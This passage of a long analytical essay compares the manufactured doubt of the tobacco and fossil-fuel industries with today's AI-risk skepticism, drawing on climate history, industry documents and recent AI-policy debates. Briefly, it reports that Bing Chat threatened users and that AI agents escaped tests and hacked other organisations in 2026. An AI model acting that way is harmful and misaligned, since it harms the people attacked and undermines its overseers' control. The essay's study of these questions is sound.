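By 1979 scientists had measured carbon dioxide continuously for two decades and seen it rise from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334. The White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how well anyone could predict the consequences. Nine scientists met for five days that July under the meteorologist Jule Charney. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues asked what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, without trying to forecast how much fuel people would burn.

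A doubling, they calculated, would initially trap about 4 watts of extra heat per square metre. They trusted this figure to within 25 percent, because researchers had checked the methods behind it in the laboratory and against satellite measurements. Getting from extra heat to warming is harder. Let λ be the extra heat that the Earth sheds to space for each degree it warms. The eventual warming is then:

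4 ÷ λ

λ depends on feedbacks, which are effects of warming that in turn increase or reduce it. λ is lower because warmer air holds more water vapour, which absorbs more heat, and because melting snow and ice expose darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight.

| What the calculation includes | λ (watts per square metre per °C) | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide alone | 4 | 1°C |
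| Water vapour as well | 2 | 2°C |
| Snow and ice as well | 1.7 ± 0.8 | 2.4°C, with a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C |

The range in the last row is lopsided because λ is in the denominator. An error of 0.8 in one direction lowers the likely warming by 0.8°C, while the same error in the other direction raises it by 2.1°C. Uncertainty about feedbacks was therefore a poor reason to expect a mild outcome.

Clouds were the worst problem. Low clouds cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, while high ones probably warm it by trapping heat. Charney and his colleagues estimated that 1 percent more cloud at every level would cut the Earth's heating by about 0.4 watts per square metre, a tenth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. A fairly modest change in cloudiness could therefore matter a great deal, and nobody knew in which direction cloudiness would change. The computer models of the time could not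 represent individual clouds, and the group called the treatment of clouds one of the models' weakest links. The group looked for a neglected process that could reduce the warming to almost nothing and could not find one.

Charney and colleagues based their final estimate on five model runs by two groups, one under Syukuro Manabe at a US government laboratory and the other under James Hansen at NASA. They took 2°C from the first group as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the second as an upper bound, then allowed another 0.5°C below and 1°C above for error. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C the most probable figure. They admitted that their bounds were "at best informed guesses".

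They also warned that the warming would lag behind its cause because the oceans could absorb heat for several decades. People might notice nothing until they had added enough carbon dioxide to make a considerable change inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that had set up the group, wrote in his foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Anyone who demanded to see the warming before acting was therefore asking for evidence that would come late.

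### Finding the human influence

To establish that people were changing the climate, scientists had to show that it had changed by more than it would vary naturally (detection) and show what caused the change, which included testing rival explanations (attribution). In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, thought that even unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more, according to EBSCO's reference article on the panel's next report.

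That report, which the panel agreed in 1995, went further than many had expected. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* put the rise in average surface temperature since the late nineteenth century at 0.3 to 0.6°C. Most studies that compared this rise with estimates of natural variation found it unlikely to be entirely natural. But a rise in the average could have many causes, so the more persuasive studies looked at where, when and at what height the air had warmed.

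The sun was the alternative cause in this argument, much as Fisher's gene had been in the argument over smoking. A brighter sun could have warmed the Earth without extra carbon dioxide. But a brighter sun should warm the upper atmosphere as well as the lower, whereas more carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper. The vertical pattern of temperature change that scientists observed did not match what they expected from the sun or from volcanoes. It was closer to the pattern in models that combined greenhouse gases with sulphate aerosols, which are tiny particles of pollution that cool the regions beneath them. The match also improved over time, as it should if a human influence was growing.

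The panel still could not say how large that influence was. Its scientists were unsure how much the climate varies naturally over a century, and they estimated this partly with the same kind of models. They concluded that "the balance of evidence" pointed to "a discernible human influence on global climate". According to the historian Spencer Weart, exhausted government delegates settled on that sentence. The British delegate suggested a subtle English word to Bert Bolin, the panel's chairman and a former member of Charney's group, and the Saudi delegates did not object to the result.

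### What opponents asked for

In a 1990 paper quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the atmospheric physicist Fred Singer described the science as some facts, "lots of uncertainty, and just plain ignorance", and wrote that it "needs more observation". He judged it "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time", and repeated that judgement in a 1991 article with the engineer Chauncey Starr and the oceanographer Roger Revelle, who had done much to draw attention to carbon dioxide. Revelle died that July, and a year later a journalist cited this judgement against Al Gore, then a US senator, as Revelle's final view. A bitter dispute followed over how much of the article Revelle had written.

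Singer had a point about the observations, since the IPCC itself did not expect unequivocal detection for years. He also objected only to drastic action, which left room for smaller steps. But his argument was weak because the oceans delay warming, as Charney's group had described eleven years earlier, so waiting for clearer observations would let more warming build up.

After 1995, opponents could less easily demand evidence of a human influence as though none existed, and some questioned the quality of the temperature records instead. *Facts on Climate Change* (1997), a compilation of passages from the IPCC's 1995 report, quotes the panel's remark that changes in instruments and measuring sites had left historical temperature data "plagued by inhomogeneities". It also quotes the panel's statement that the trend in global temperature gave, at best, "circumstantial support" for a human influence.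 Both quotations are fair, but the second concerns only the global average, and the panel's main argument for attribution rested on patterns of temperature change. The compilation does quote the panel on patterns, but the sentence it uses says that such studies had not yet measured the size of the human effect. A reader could easily have taken that to mean they had found no effect.

*Broad Consensus or "Scientific Cleansing"?* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes an organised attack on the IPCC's report in 1996 by the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, and scientists who rejected the report's conclusions. They complained that someone had altered the text to sound more certain than the version governments had approved.

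Other demands concerned the feedbacks in the mechanism, which were open to argument even though nobody could seriously deny that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. In an essay that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published in the early 1990s, the meteorologist Richard Lindzen denied that there was any substantive basis for predicting sizeable warming. Charney's group had consulted Lindzen. He thought that water vapour and clouds would limit warming, while most of his colleagues expected them to amplify it. Like Fisher, he offered a specific alternative that other scientists could test, and later measurements showed that water vapour does amplify warming.

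AccuWeather's *Changing Weather*, a report for the Global Climate Coalition, offered no such alternative. It listed theories of why the climate had changed in the distant past, including the sun's strength, the Earth's orbit, volcanoes, meteorite showers and "most recently" the greenhouse effect. The list presented the greenhouse effect, a well-tested piece of physics, as just one theory among several, and as a recent one, although Arrhenius had used it to explain the ice ages a century earlier. The geochemist Wallace Broecker, in an essay for OpenMind, describes doubters who pointed to a period when temperatures levelled off and preferred to believe that the changes were natural, perhaps caused by the sun. He was convinced that carbon dioxide was warming the planet, but he conceded that its effects were not yet beyond the range of natural fluctuations.

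The computer models were an easier target because their faults were visible. *Climate Change*, a 1997 collection of quotations, includes the complaint that models given historical climate data "do not reach the correct result". Earlier models that left out aerosols had indeed overestimated twentieth-century warming. But the critics exaggerated how much the prediction of warming depended on elaborate models. Charney's group had trusted its conclusion largely because simpler calculations, which a physicist could follow step by step, gave similar answers. Without the elaborate models, the group would still have had its range of 1.6 to 4.5°C, but it would have known less about how warming, rainfall and snow cover would vary from place to place.

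In April 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, circulated a plan that combined these demands, the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998). The team that drafted it included staff from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern and several think tanks. One member, Steve Milloy, represented a group that Philip Morris had helped to create. The team wanted to stop the United States from ratifying the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. They wrote that the case for the treaty rested on highly uncertain forecasting models, that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing, and that if it was, nobody knew whether people had any influence on it.

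The team defined victory as the point when "average citizens" recognised "uncertainties in climate science" and those uncertainties were part of conventional wisdom. It planned to recruit five scientists with no long history in the debate and train them to speak to the press. It proposed $600,000 for media work, plus paid advertising, and $5 million over at least two years for a science information centre. Walker suggested tracking progress by the share of Americans who saw significant uncertainty, the share of articles that raised questions, and the number of sceptical scientists on talk radio. Resolving the scientific uncertainty would not have changed any of these figures unless the public had noticed. The plan is a clear example of what Baum calls politicized skepticism.

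The document was also a draft, so it cannot show what its sponsors eventually paid for. Someone leaked it to *The New York Times* that year, according to AP's *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats*. It also does not read as if Walker's team privately believed the opposite. They told one another that most true climate scientists thought the evidence did not support the treaty, and some of the team may have believed it.

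Political conviction could have the same effect as money. *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a small group of scientists moved from defending tobacco to disputes over the ozone hole and the climate. One of them was the physicist Frederick Seitz, whom the tobacco industry had recruited. Teagarden's (2018) summary of the book notes that Oreskes and Conway attribute these scientists' behaviour mainly to a fierce attachment to free markets and a fear of socialism.

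### What the companies knew

The Global Climate Coalition had better information than it gave the public. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein of the oil company Mobil drafted a guide to climate science for the Coalition. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes him as writing that the basis of the greenhouse effect and the potential effect of human emissions on the climate are "well established and cannot be denied". Bernstein also reviewed what he called contrarian theories, including work by Lindzen and the climatologist Patrick Michaels. He thought these theories raised interesting questions but offered no convincing arguments against the conventional model.

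Before making the guide public, members of the Coalition removed the passages on scientific agreement and the last five pages, which answered the contrarian theories. The Coalition's newsletter from that December cited Lindzen and Michaels and promoted the likelihood of natural warming. Climate Files' *1995 GCC Year-End Climate Watch Bulletin Vol. 3 Issue 5* points out this contrast and describes the Coalition's members as companies in the car, electricity, manufacturing, oil and mining industries. Bernstein's draft had also stressed what remained uncertain, and the Coalition kept that material.

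Exxon's scientists had gone further and forecast future temperatures. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal company documents and 72 journal papers with company authors. Twelve of these documents and papers, dated from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Company scientists had produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

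The three researchers converted the original graphs into numbers and compared them with the temperatures that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the observed trend by no more than the margin of statistical error. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections were accurate. Some came from a single graph showing several scenarios, and when the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 were accurate. The study's headline range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these two counts. A second test allowed for differences between the greenhouse gas levels that a model had assumed and those that occurred, and 75 percent were accurate on either count.

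The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists' projections. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The projections scored 67 percent on average. By the same measure of temperature over time, the forecasts Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. An Exxon graph from 1982, in a briefing marked as proprietary, scored 82 percent. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by 2000, plus or minus five years, and the IPCC's 1995 finding came at the early end of that range.

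These results are easy to overstate. Five of the twelve documents were journal papers that anyone could read. Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known that the forecast would prove accurate, and the earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming. Supran and colleagues disclose that Supran and Oreskes gave expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. But others can check their method, and ExxonMobil's reply hardly contradicts them. A company representative says in *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, a news report on the study, that the company's understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community". This is close to what the study found and makes the company's public statements harder to defend.

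In 2000 ExxonMobil told the public that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused significant warming, and suggested solar activity, volcanoes and the Pacific weather pattern El Niño as possible influences. In 2005 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, was still talking on television about sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. Two years later the company's website said that gaps in the models and natural variability made it hard to know how much of the recent change was human. In 2013 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said there was uncertainty about the principal drivers of climate change.

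### Did the demands follow the weakest evidence?

In both campaigns, the demand mostly fell on whichever kind of evidence was weakest at the time.

| Dispute | Strongest evidence | Weakest evidence | What opponents demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, 1950s | Death rates among smokers and non-smokers | Mechanism, and animals that had inhaled smoke | Experimental proof |
| Climate, about 1990 | Physics of carbon dioxide | Observed warming with a human cause | More observation |
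| Climate, 1995 to 2000 | Physics, and a measured rise in temperature | Clouds, models and the size of the human share | Better models, and certainty about causes |

Several documents do not fit this pattern. Walker's team wrote in 1998 that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing, although the IPCC had by then reported warming over the previous century with a fairly narrow margin of error. They were attacking strong evidence, as the tobacco companies were in 1954 when they claimed that the statistics on smoking could apply equally to other parts of modern life. *Critical Issues in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Third Assessment Report* (Bernstein 2001), a paper for the Petroleum Institute, still had a chapter on whether the temperature had risen in the twentieth century. However, the chapter heading asks this as a question and does not deny the warming, and Bernstein's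 earlier draft suggests that he knew the science well.

Some demands for proof also continued after scientists had supplied the evidence that was originally missing. Raymond and Tillerson kept questioning the human role in climate change after scientists had greatly strengthened the case for it. Similarly, a Reynolds scientist testified in 1998, after the p53 experiment, that nobody had established that smoking by itself causes disease.

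Opponents of the treaty also objected to its cost. According to Walker, this had been their main argument, and industry had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues". A 1989 Exxon strategy memo had also advised more emphasis on costs and political realities. If Walker was right, demands for evidence were a minor part of the campaign until 1998. But his team was asking for money to contest the science, so it had a reason to say that nobody had yet done so properly. Edwards and Schneider also describe a major attack on the science in 1996.

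Honest scientists also ask for more research where the evidence is weak. The IPCC's research priorities in 1995 included clouds, the sun's output and better long-term records, which the industry also kept raising. Asking for such research therefore does not show whether a person wants an answer. The Coalition's treatment of its own guide is better evidence, because its members had a written answer to the theories of natural warming and removed it before anyone else could read it.

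## The case that AI risk skeptics repeat the pattern

In 2018, Seth Baum made an early version of the comparison in the *October Newsletter* of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he helped to found. He wrote that he was helping to transfer insights from debates about global warming to debates about AI. He wanted to know whether anyone might one day spread doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, for political ends.

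### What Baum expected

Baum admitted that the distinction between politicized and honest skepticism is unclear. One statement can serve both purposes, and other people can use an honest doubter's arguments dishonestly.

He had several reasons to expect the political kind. Companies that might build superintelligence, such as Google, Facebook and Tencent, could afford a campaign as large as the tobacco industry's. Companies had generally run such campaigns only when profits were at stake, and in 2018 nobody knew how much money advanced AI would make. It now brings in a great deal. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* puts the revenue of the AI developer Anthropic at an annual rate of $45 billion in May 2026.

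A company that wanted to spread doubt would also find many existing skeptics to draw on. AI researchers failed to keep the grand promises they made in the field's early decades, and Britain's main research council slashed its AI funding after a critical report in 1973. Such episodes left many computer scientists distrustful of talk of superintelligence. Most of the skeptics Baum looked at seemed to have no industry ties, which he thought would make their doubts more persuasive if a company amplified them. Those who understand the technology best are also those who would build it, which Baum compared to having the agronomists who grow tobacco study its effect on cancer.

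His last reason was that the uncertainty would probably persist. The core of climate science is physics that a simple laboratory experiment can demonstrate. Forecasts about superintelligence depend on ideas about intelligence, which are much less settled, and nobody can safely test a system whose mere existence might be catastrophic. Baum therefore thought scholars were less likely to reach a consensus on superintelligence than on the climate. Lasting uncertainty is a good reason to expect politicized skepticism to persist, but it would sustain honest skepticism for just as long.

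When Baum looked for politicized skepticism in 2018, he found only hints of it. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and skeptics mostly did not attack the scholars who disagreed with them. One AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, had quoted someone comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump. Etzioni then apologized, which tobacco's defenders rarely did. Only two of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence dismissed concerns about the risks. Baum thought some academics might be protecting their field's reputation and executives such as Mark Zuckerberg might be trying to avoid regulation, but he said the suspicion about Zuckerberg might be conjecture. Much of the skepticism seemed honest to him, and he took no position on whether it was correct.

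*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes long social media threads "exposing" former AI company employees and others who had given warnings, and tabloid articles that looked as if somebody might have planted them. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of this, though he grants that well-funded groups were also spreading the warnings. If he is right, the backlash resembles the tobacco campaign more closely than anything Baum found. But the people behind it mostly attacked the motives of those who gave warnings, which is a different tactic from demanding proof of a mechanism.

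### Conflict of interest and the word "denier"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the argument about money more bluntly in 2021, in a paper he wrote alone that was the first version of his survey with Ambartsoumean. He wrote that tobacco representatives had assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies had rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". He argued that because AI researchers' careers, funding and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI, they would find it hard to accept that their product might be unsafe and would fear that any concession could lead to a slowdown or a ban.

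A conflict of interest is a reason to trust a person's assurances less, but the person's arguments still need an answer, as Ronald Fisher's did. The evidence for Yampolskiy's precedents is also stronger than the evidence he had about AI. Historians have read the tobacco and oil companies' internal documents, which show that the companies knew their public claims were wrong. Yampolskiy could show that AI developers have a similar incentive, but not that they privately believed something different from what they told the public.

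Yampolskiy dates his first use of the term "AI risk denier" to 2015. In the 2021 survey he defined AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, basing the wording on Wikipedia's article about climate change denial. The definition requires such a consensus, and he cited open letters with thousands of signatures, which showed broad agreement that AI safety deserves resources.

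Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites later and better evidence, a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Someone who calls the danger absurd therefore disagrees with most of the researchers surveyed. But the survey shows agreement only that a catastrophe is possible and worth studying. Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent disagrees with a narrow majority about how likely it is, which is quite different from denying that smoking causes cancer.

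Yampolskiy made part of this concession himself. He wrote that doubt about future superintelligent systems is reasonably called skepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. He reserved "pure denialism" for people who see no risk in the systems already in use. He still thought misplaced doubt about AI might do more damage than doubt about the climate, because there could be less time to correct the mistake. He compared a rapid move from human-level AI to superintelligence to a temperature rise of 100 degrees in a week.

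### Calls for "evidence-based" policy

In 2025, Casper and colleagues made the fullest historical case against people who wanted governments to delay regulating AI until the evidence was better. Several of them were arguing over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to guard against mass casualties and other "critical harm". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren praised the veto in a statement published by the committee's Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and said that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

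Others made the point more generally. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit themselves heavily. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, said there was no massive evidence that AI discriminates against people.

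Casper and colleagues rightly warn against treating these people as a bloc. Helberg was not talking about catastrophe, and Lofgren disagreed with him about discrimination. Her August 2024 letter to the bill's author, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, listed discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses among the "demonstrable AI risks" that the bill largely ignored. The tobacco companies, by contrast, never told Congress that it should regulate a different proven harm of their product instead.

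All of these people asked for data on harm rather than a mechanism, much as Fred Singer asked for more observation of the climate in 1990. Their request fits the pattern from tobacco and climate denial because the argument for AI catastrophe lacks observational evidence more than anything else.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a poor guide to the danger because of how researchers and companies produce it. Companies disclose what suits them. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report that could have taught other researchers what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure. Openly prejudiced answers from a chatbot are easy to find and train away, but subtler prejudices remain after training, and many standard tests of whether a model is harmless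 mostly measure how capable it is.

AI researchers have blind spots too. Most come from a small part of the world's population, and Casper and colleagues fear that they will overlook problems such as caste bias in India. A review of 100 influential machine learning papers found that their authors cared far more about performance than about users' rights or ethics. Hiscott (2025) adds in *Smokescreen* that only two percent of those papers mentioned any possible negative effect. Many researchers also work for or take money from the companies that regulation would affect.

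The bias most relevant to catastrophe is the tendency to discount events that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. But if there were warnings to neglect, there was evidence of the danger before the disaster, and the mistake was to ignore it. The example therefore supports their case less than it seems to, because people disagree about the quality of the warnings of AI catastrophe.

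If the evidence is biased in these ways, silence about a danger is less reassuring. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a particular danger is real. If a real danger would have come to light four times in five, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 17 percent. If secrecy means it would have come to light only one time in five, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 44 percent. But silence never raises the estimate. Accounting for bias in the evidence can stop people from dismissing a danger too early, but they still need some other reason to believe in it.

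The argument works best against people who oppose collecting evidence and then complain that there isn't any. Clarence Cook Little, for example, waited for experimental proof against cigarettes while declining to fund animal experiments. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with process regulation, such as rules on reporting and documentation, partly because it would produce the missing evidence. They also complain that Bommasani and his co-authors, some of whom had undisclosed industry ties, set goals too vague for anyone to meet. One goal was a taxonomy of AI's risks, although other researchers had already published a large one. The complaint is fair, because a demand may never end if nobody can tell when it has been met. But Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and a registry, which would help supply the evidence, though they did not say what regulators should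 do about either.

### Three quotations with the subject removed

Casper and colleagues also quiz their readers with three quotations, removing the words that would give away the subject and asking who was talking about AI. In the first, the speaker opposes taking any action without "reasonably positive evidence" to support it. In the second, the writers concede that certain risks may justify a precaution but add that "current evidence suggests otherwise." In the third, the author finds the science too uncertain to justify drastic action.

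The first quotation comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965. The second comes from a letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent Newsom about SB 1047, and the third comes from Singer and is about the climate.

The quotations are hard to tell apart, and a witness once used such language to defend cigarettes, which is a reason not to find it reassuring. But the quiz leaves out the evidence each speaker was discussing, and the three cases differ most in that evidence. *Blowing Smoke* quotes the Surgeon General's committee, which had concluded a year before the doctor testified that smoking is "causally related to lung cancer in men". In 1990, well-tested physics contradicted Singer, though clear observations did not yet. In 2024, Lofgren was responding to an argument about systems that nobody had built. "Current evidence suggests otherwise" would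 have been false about cigarettes in 1965 but was at least arguable about AI in 2024, although it might have been more accurate for her to say that there was little evidence either way.

The quiz also includes only demands for evidence that Casper and colleagues regard as harmful or mistaken. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, lists several alarms that came to nothing, including the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. A physicist who answered that current evidence suggested otherwise was right. Adding the physicist to the quiz would not make it easier, because people use these words whether they are right or wrong.

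Hiscott thinks it reasonable to worry that AI companies might copy the tobacco industry, but she notes that some leading figures in AI publicize the dangers of their own products, which tobacco executives did not. She argues that if the best theories indicate a danger, that should be enough, even well short of proof, to justify a thorough investigation, though she does not go as far as calling for a ban.

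### What Oreskes said about AI

Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, discussed AI in *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. The Center for Humane Technology, which works on AI risk, produces the podcast, and the host put the comparison to her in leading terms. He said that when former OpenAI employees raised safety concerns, the company answered that it believed in a science-based approach to risk, which made the employees sound as if they were worried about science fiction.

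Oreskes replied that she gets "a little nervous" when people call for a scientific approach, because it could be "an excuse to push off regulations", but said she would need to know more about who these people were and what they meant. She was more critical of the resistance to regulation from some parts of the AI industry, which she later called "really scary and really bad".

She probably did not have catastrophe in mind. The host had mentioned loss of control, and she agreed that the risks and rewards of AI were both huge. But she compared AI to the chemical industry, which made many useful products and some very harmful ones, and hid what it knew about the harm. When she discussed particular worries about AI, she talked about people losing their jobs and suggested consulting labour historians and psychologists who study children. People can observe and count these harms as they occur,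 as they did with tobacco.

Her remedy also suits harms of that kind. She proposed an AI safety commission with a renewable ten-year term, and rules modelled on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The protocol's members set dates for reviewing the evidence and could tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more. She would begin with the least regulation likely to work. This approach lets governments act before they are certain, but it relies on their being able to correct a mistake, which they could not do after an AI catastrophe.

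Oreskes also explained that she and Erik Conway first recognised manufactured doubt when they saw prominent physicists attacking research far outside their own field, in business magazines instead of scientific journals. These signs are not much help with AI, because both sides make their case in magazines and on podcasts, and many people on each side come from other fields. The physicists' private papers settled the matter, because in them the physicists discussed politics rather than whether smoking causes cancer. Proving the same about AI risk skeptics would require similar documents.

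### Denial on the left

In 2026 several left-wing writers accused their own side of repeating the pattern. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, told his fellow progressives that "the deniers are us." He recalled how climate deniers had retreated from one position to the next, saying first that the climate wasn't warming, then that people weren't responsible, then that the warming wouldn't be so bad, and finally that it would cost too much to stop. He saw AI skeptics doing the same, saying first that chatbots only imitate text, then that AI would never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that the whole industry was a financial bubble.

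Bregman is right that many skeptics badly underestimated AI. He cites measurements by the research group METR, which found that in 2022 AI could complete, without help, programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. By early 2026 it could complete tasks that take 12 hours. This matters because the argument for catastrophe requires very capable systems. But most of the skeptics' retreats he lists concern whether AI works and makes money, and someone who was wrong about both can still have a good objection to the claim that AI will escape human control. Bregman finds METR's graph scarier than the carbon dioxide graph Al Gore used to warn about the climate. Scientists could convert Gore's graph into degrees of warming, with a margin of error, but no one has a similar way to convert hours of programming into a probability of catastrophe.

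Bregman focuses on the dangers of biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. He also rejects a moratorium on AI and says that shouting "no" and hoping the technology goes away is the left's version of climate denial. Some of the people most worried about AI catastrophe want a halt, so his "deniers" include people Yampolskiy would never have called deniers.

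*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) appeared that September in *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had then resigned and warned of human extinction by the end of the decade. Futrelle used "deniers" for progressive critics who dismissed such reports as marketing hype. He found this explanation implausible in Coxon's case because Coxon had attacked the company as he left.

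Futrelle meant both catastrophe and nearer harms. He took talk of extinction seriously but did not base his case for regulation on it. He pointed out that criminals could direct a similar swarm of agents at government websites or water treatment plants even if AI never acts against its operators.

Phillips writes that some critics on the left dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", a term coined by the scholar Lee Vinsel for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Phillips replies that a warning can be useful to a company and also true, so people still have to look at the evidence. He also quotes the left-wing magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, who was confused about how AI could kill everyone on Earth and asked, "What's the mechanism?"

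Of the statements these writers criticise, Robinson's comes closest to a demand for mechanism. But he did not say the danger was unproven until somebody answered, and he may simply have wanted to know. He and the other critics whom Futrelle and Phillips describe also differ from the tobacco companies, which were defending their own product. These critics distrust the AI industry and think it exaggerates what its products can do.

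That difference matters less than it seems, because the tobacco companies also made good use of scientists whose doubts were sincere. A critic who dislikes AI companies could likewise help them by persuading people that the danger is imaginary.

### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but their claims fit together. The argument doesn't depend on skeptics being dishonest, because a bad standard of proof causes delay whoever proposes it. But there must be good grounds for thinking that AI catastrophe is possible. Otherwise, the same reasoning would have justified worrying that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes.

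1. **Historical.** Tobacco and fossil fuel companies answered evidence of harm by demanding more proof, and they went on doing so after scientists had supplied much of it.
2. **Historical.** These demands helped to delay government action, and people suffered harm that earlier action could have reduced.
3. **Motive.** AI developers could lose a great deal of money through regulation, so they have a similar reason to encourage doubt, and they can make use of honest doubters.
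4. **Evidence.** Developers control much of what the public knows about their systems, so a lack of published evidence of danger is only weakly reassuring.
5. **Evidence.** Theory, together with the failures of control seen so far, makes AI catastrophe a serious possibility.
6. **Evidence.** Conclusive proof might come only with the catastrophe itself, when nobody could act on it.
7. **Conclusion.** Governments should therefore not wait for a rigorous theory of AI catastrophe, or for data on past cases, before they take the danger seriously.

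## The case that the comparison is unfair

Critics of the comparison say that tobacco companies and climate deniers rejected existing data, while AI risk skeptics are pointing out a lack of data. When tobacco's defenders asked Congress for better evidence in 1965, researchers had already followed several hundred thousand people and counted how many smokers died of lung cancer. Nobody can make such a count for AI catastrophe. On this view, people who ask for this kind of evidence about AI are right that it is missing, and it is inaccurate to call them deniers.

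### How much evidence makes someone a denier?

One participant in an online discussion of AI risk objected to the word for this reason, while accepting that the risk is real. The other participant thought it irrational, or at least uninformed, to deny that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and considered the situation quite similar to climate change. The objector agreed about the priority but guessed that climate scientists had trillions of data points or more, while AI researchers had about a hundred at most. Evidence on the scale of climate science can persuade people who start out very doubtful, but with only a hundred data points, people's prior beliefs matter much more.

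The likelihood ratio is a better measure of evidence than the number of data points, since a million readings from one broken thermometer are worth very little. The ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying a person's initial odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards. Suppose one person initially gives a danger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and another gives it a 1 in 5 chance.

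| Initial belief | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 1 in 5 | 83 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

Both people can reason correctly from the weaker evidence and still end up 81 percentage points apart. They almost agree when the evidence is stronger, and anyone who still doubts the danger then either started out almost certain that there was none or has ignored the evidence. The evidence against smoking was of the stronger kind by 1964. The evidence for AI catastrophe is much closer to the weaker kind, so a person can doubt that danger without ignoring anything.

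The objection fits tobacco better than climate. When Fred Singer asked for more observation in 1990, the observations he wanted were missing, but well-tested physics already predicted the warming. So it can be unreasonable to demand missing data when another kind of evidence is strong enough. People who accept the comparison think theory provides that evidence for AI risk. But researchers have tested only the early steps of that theory, such as the claim that training can produce unintended aims, so it is not yet as strong as the physics of carbon dioxide was.

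In 2023 it was also easier to say that there was no data than it is now, because AI agents have since escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Skeptics have never all asked for the same thing, and only a few have asked for a mechanism. Some have changed what they ask for as the evidence has changed.

### Cowen's request for a model

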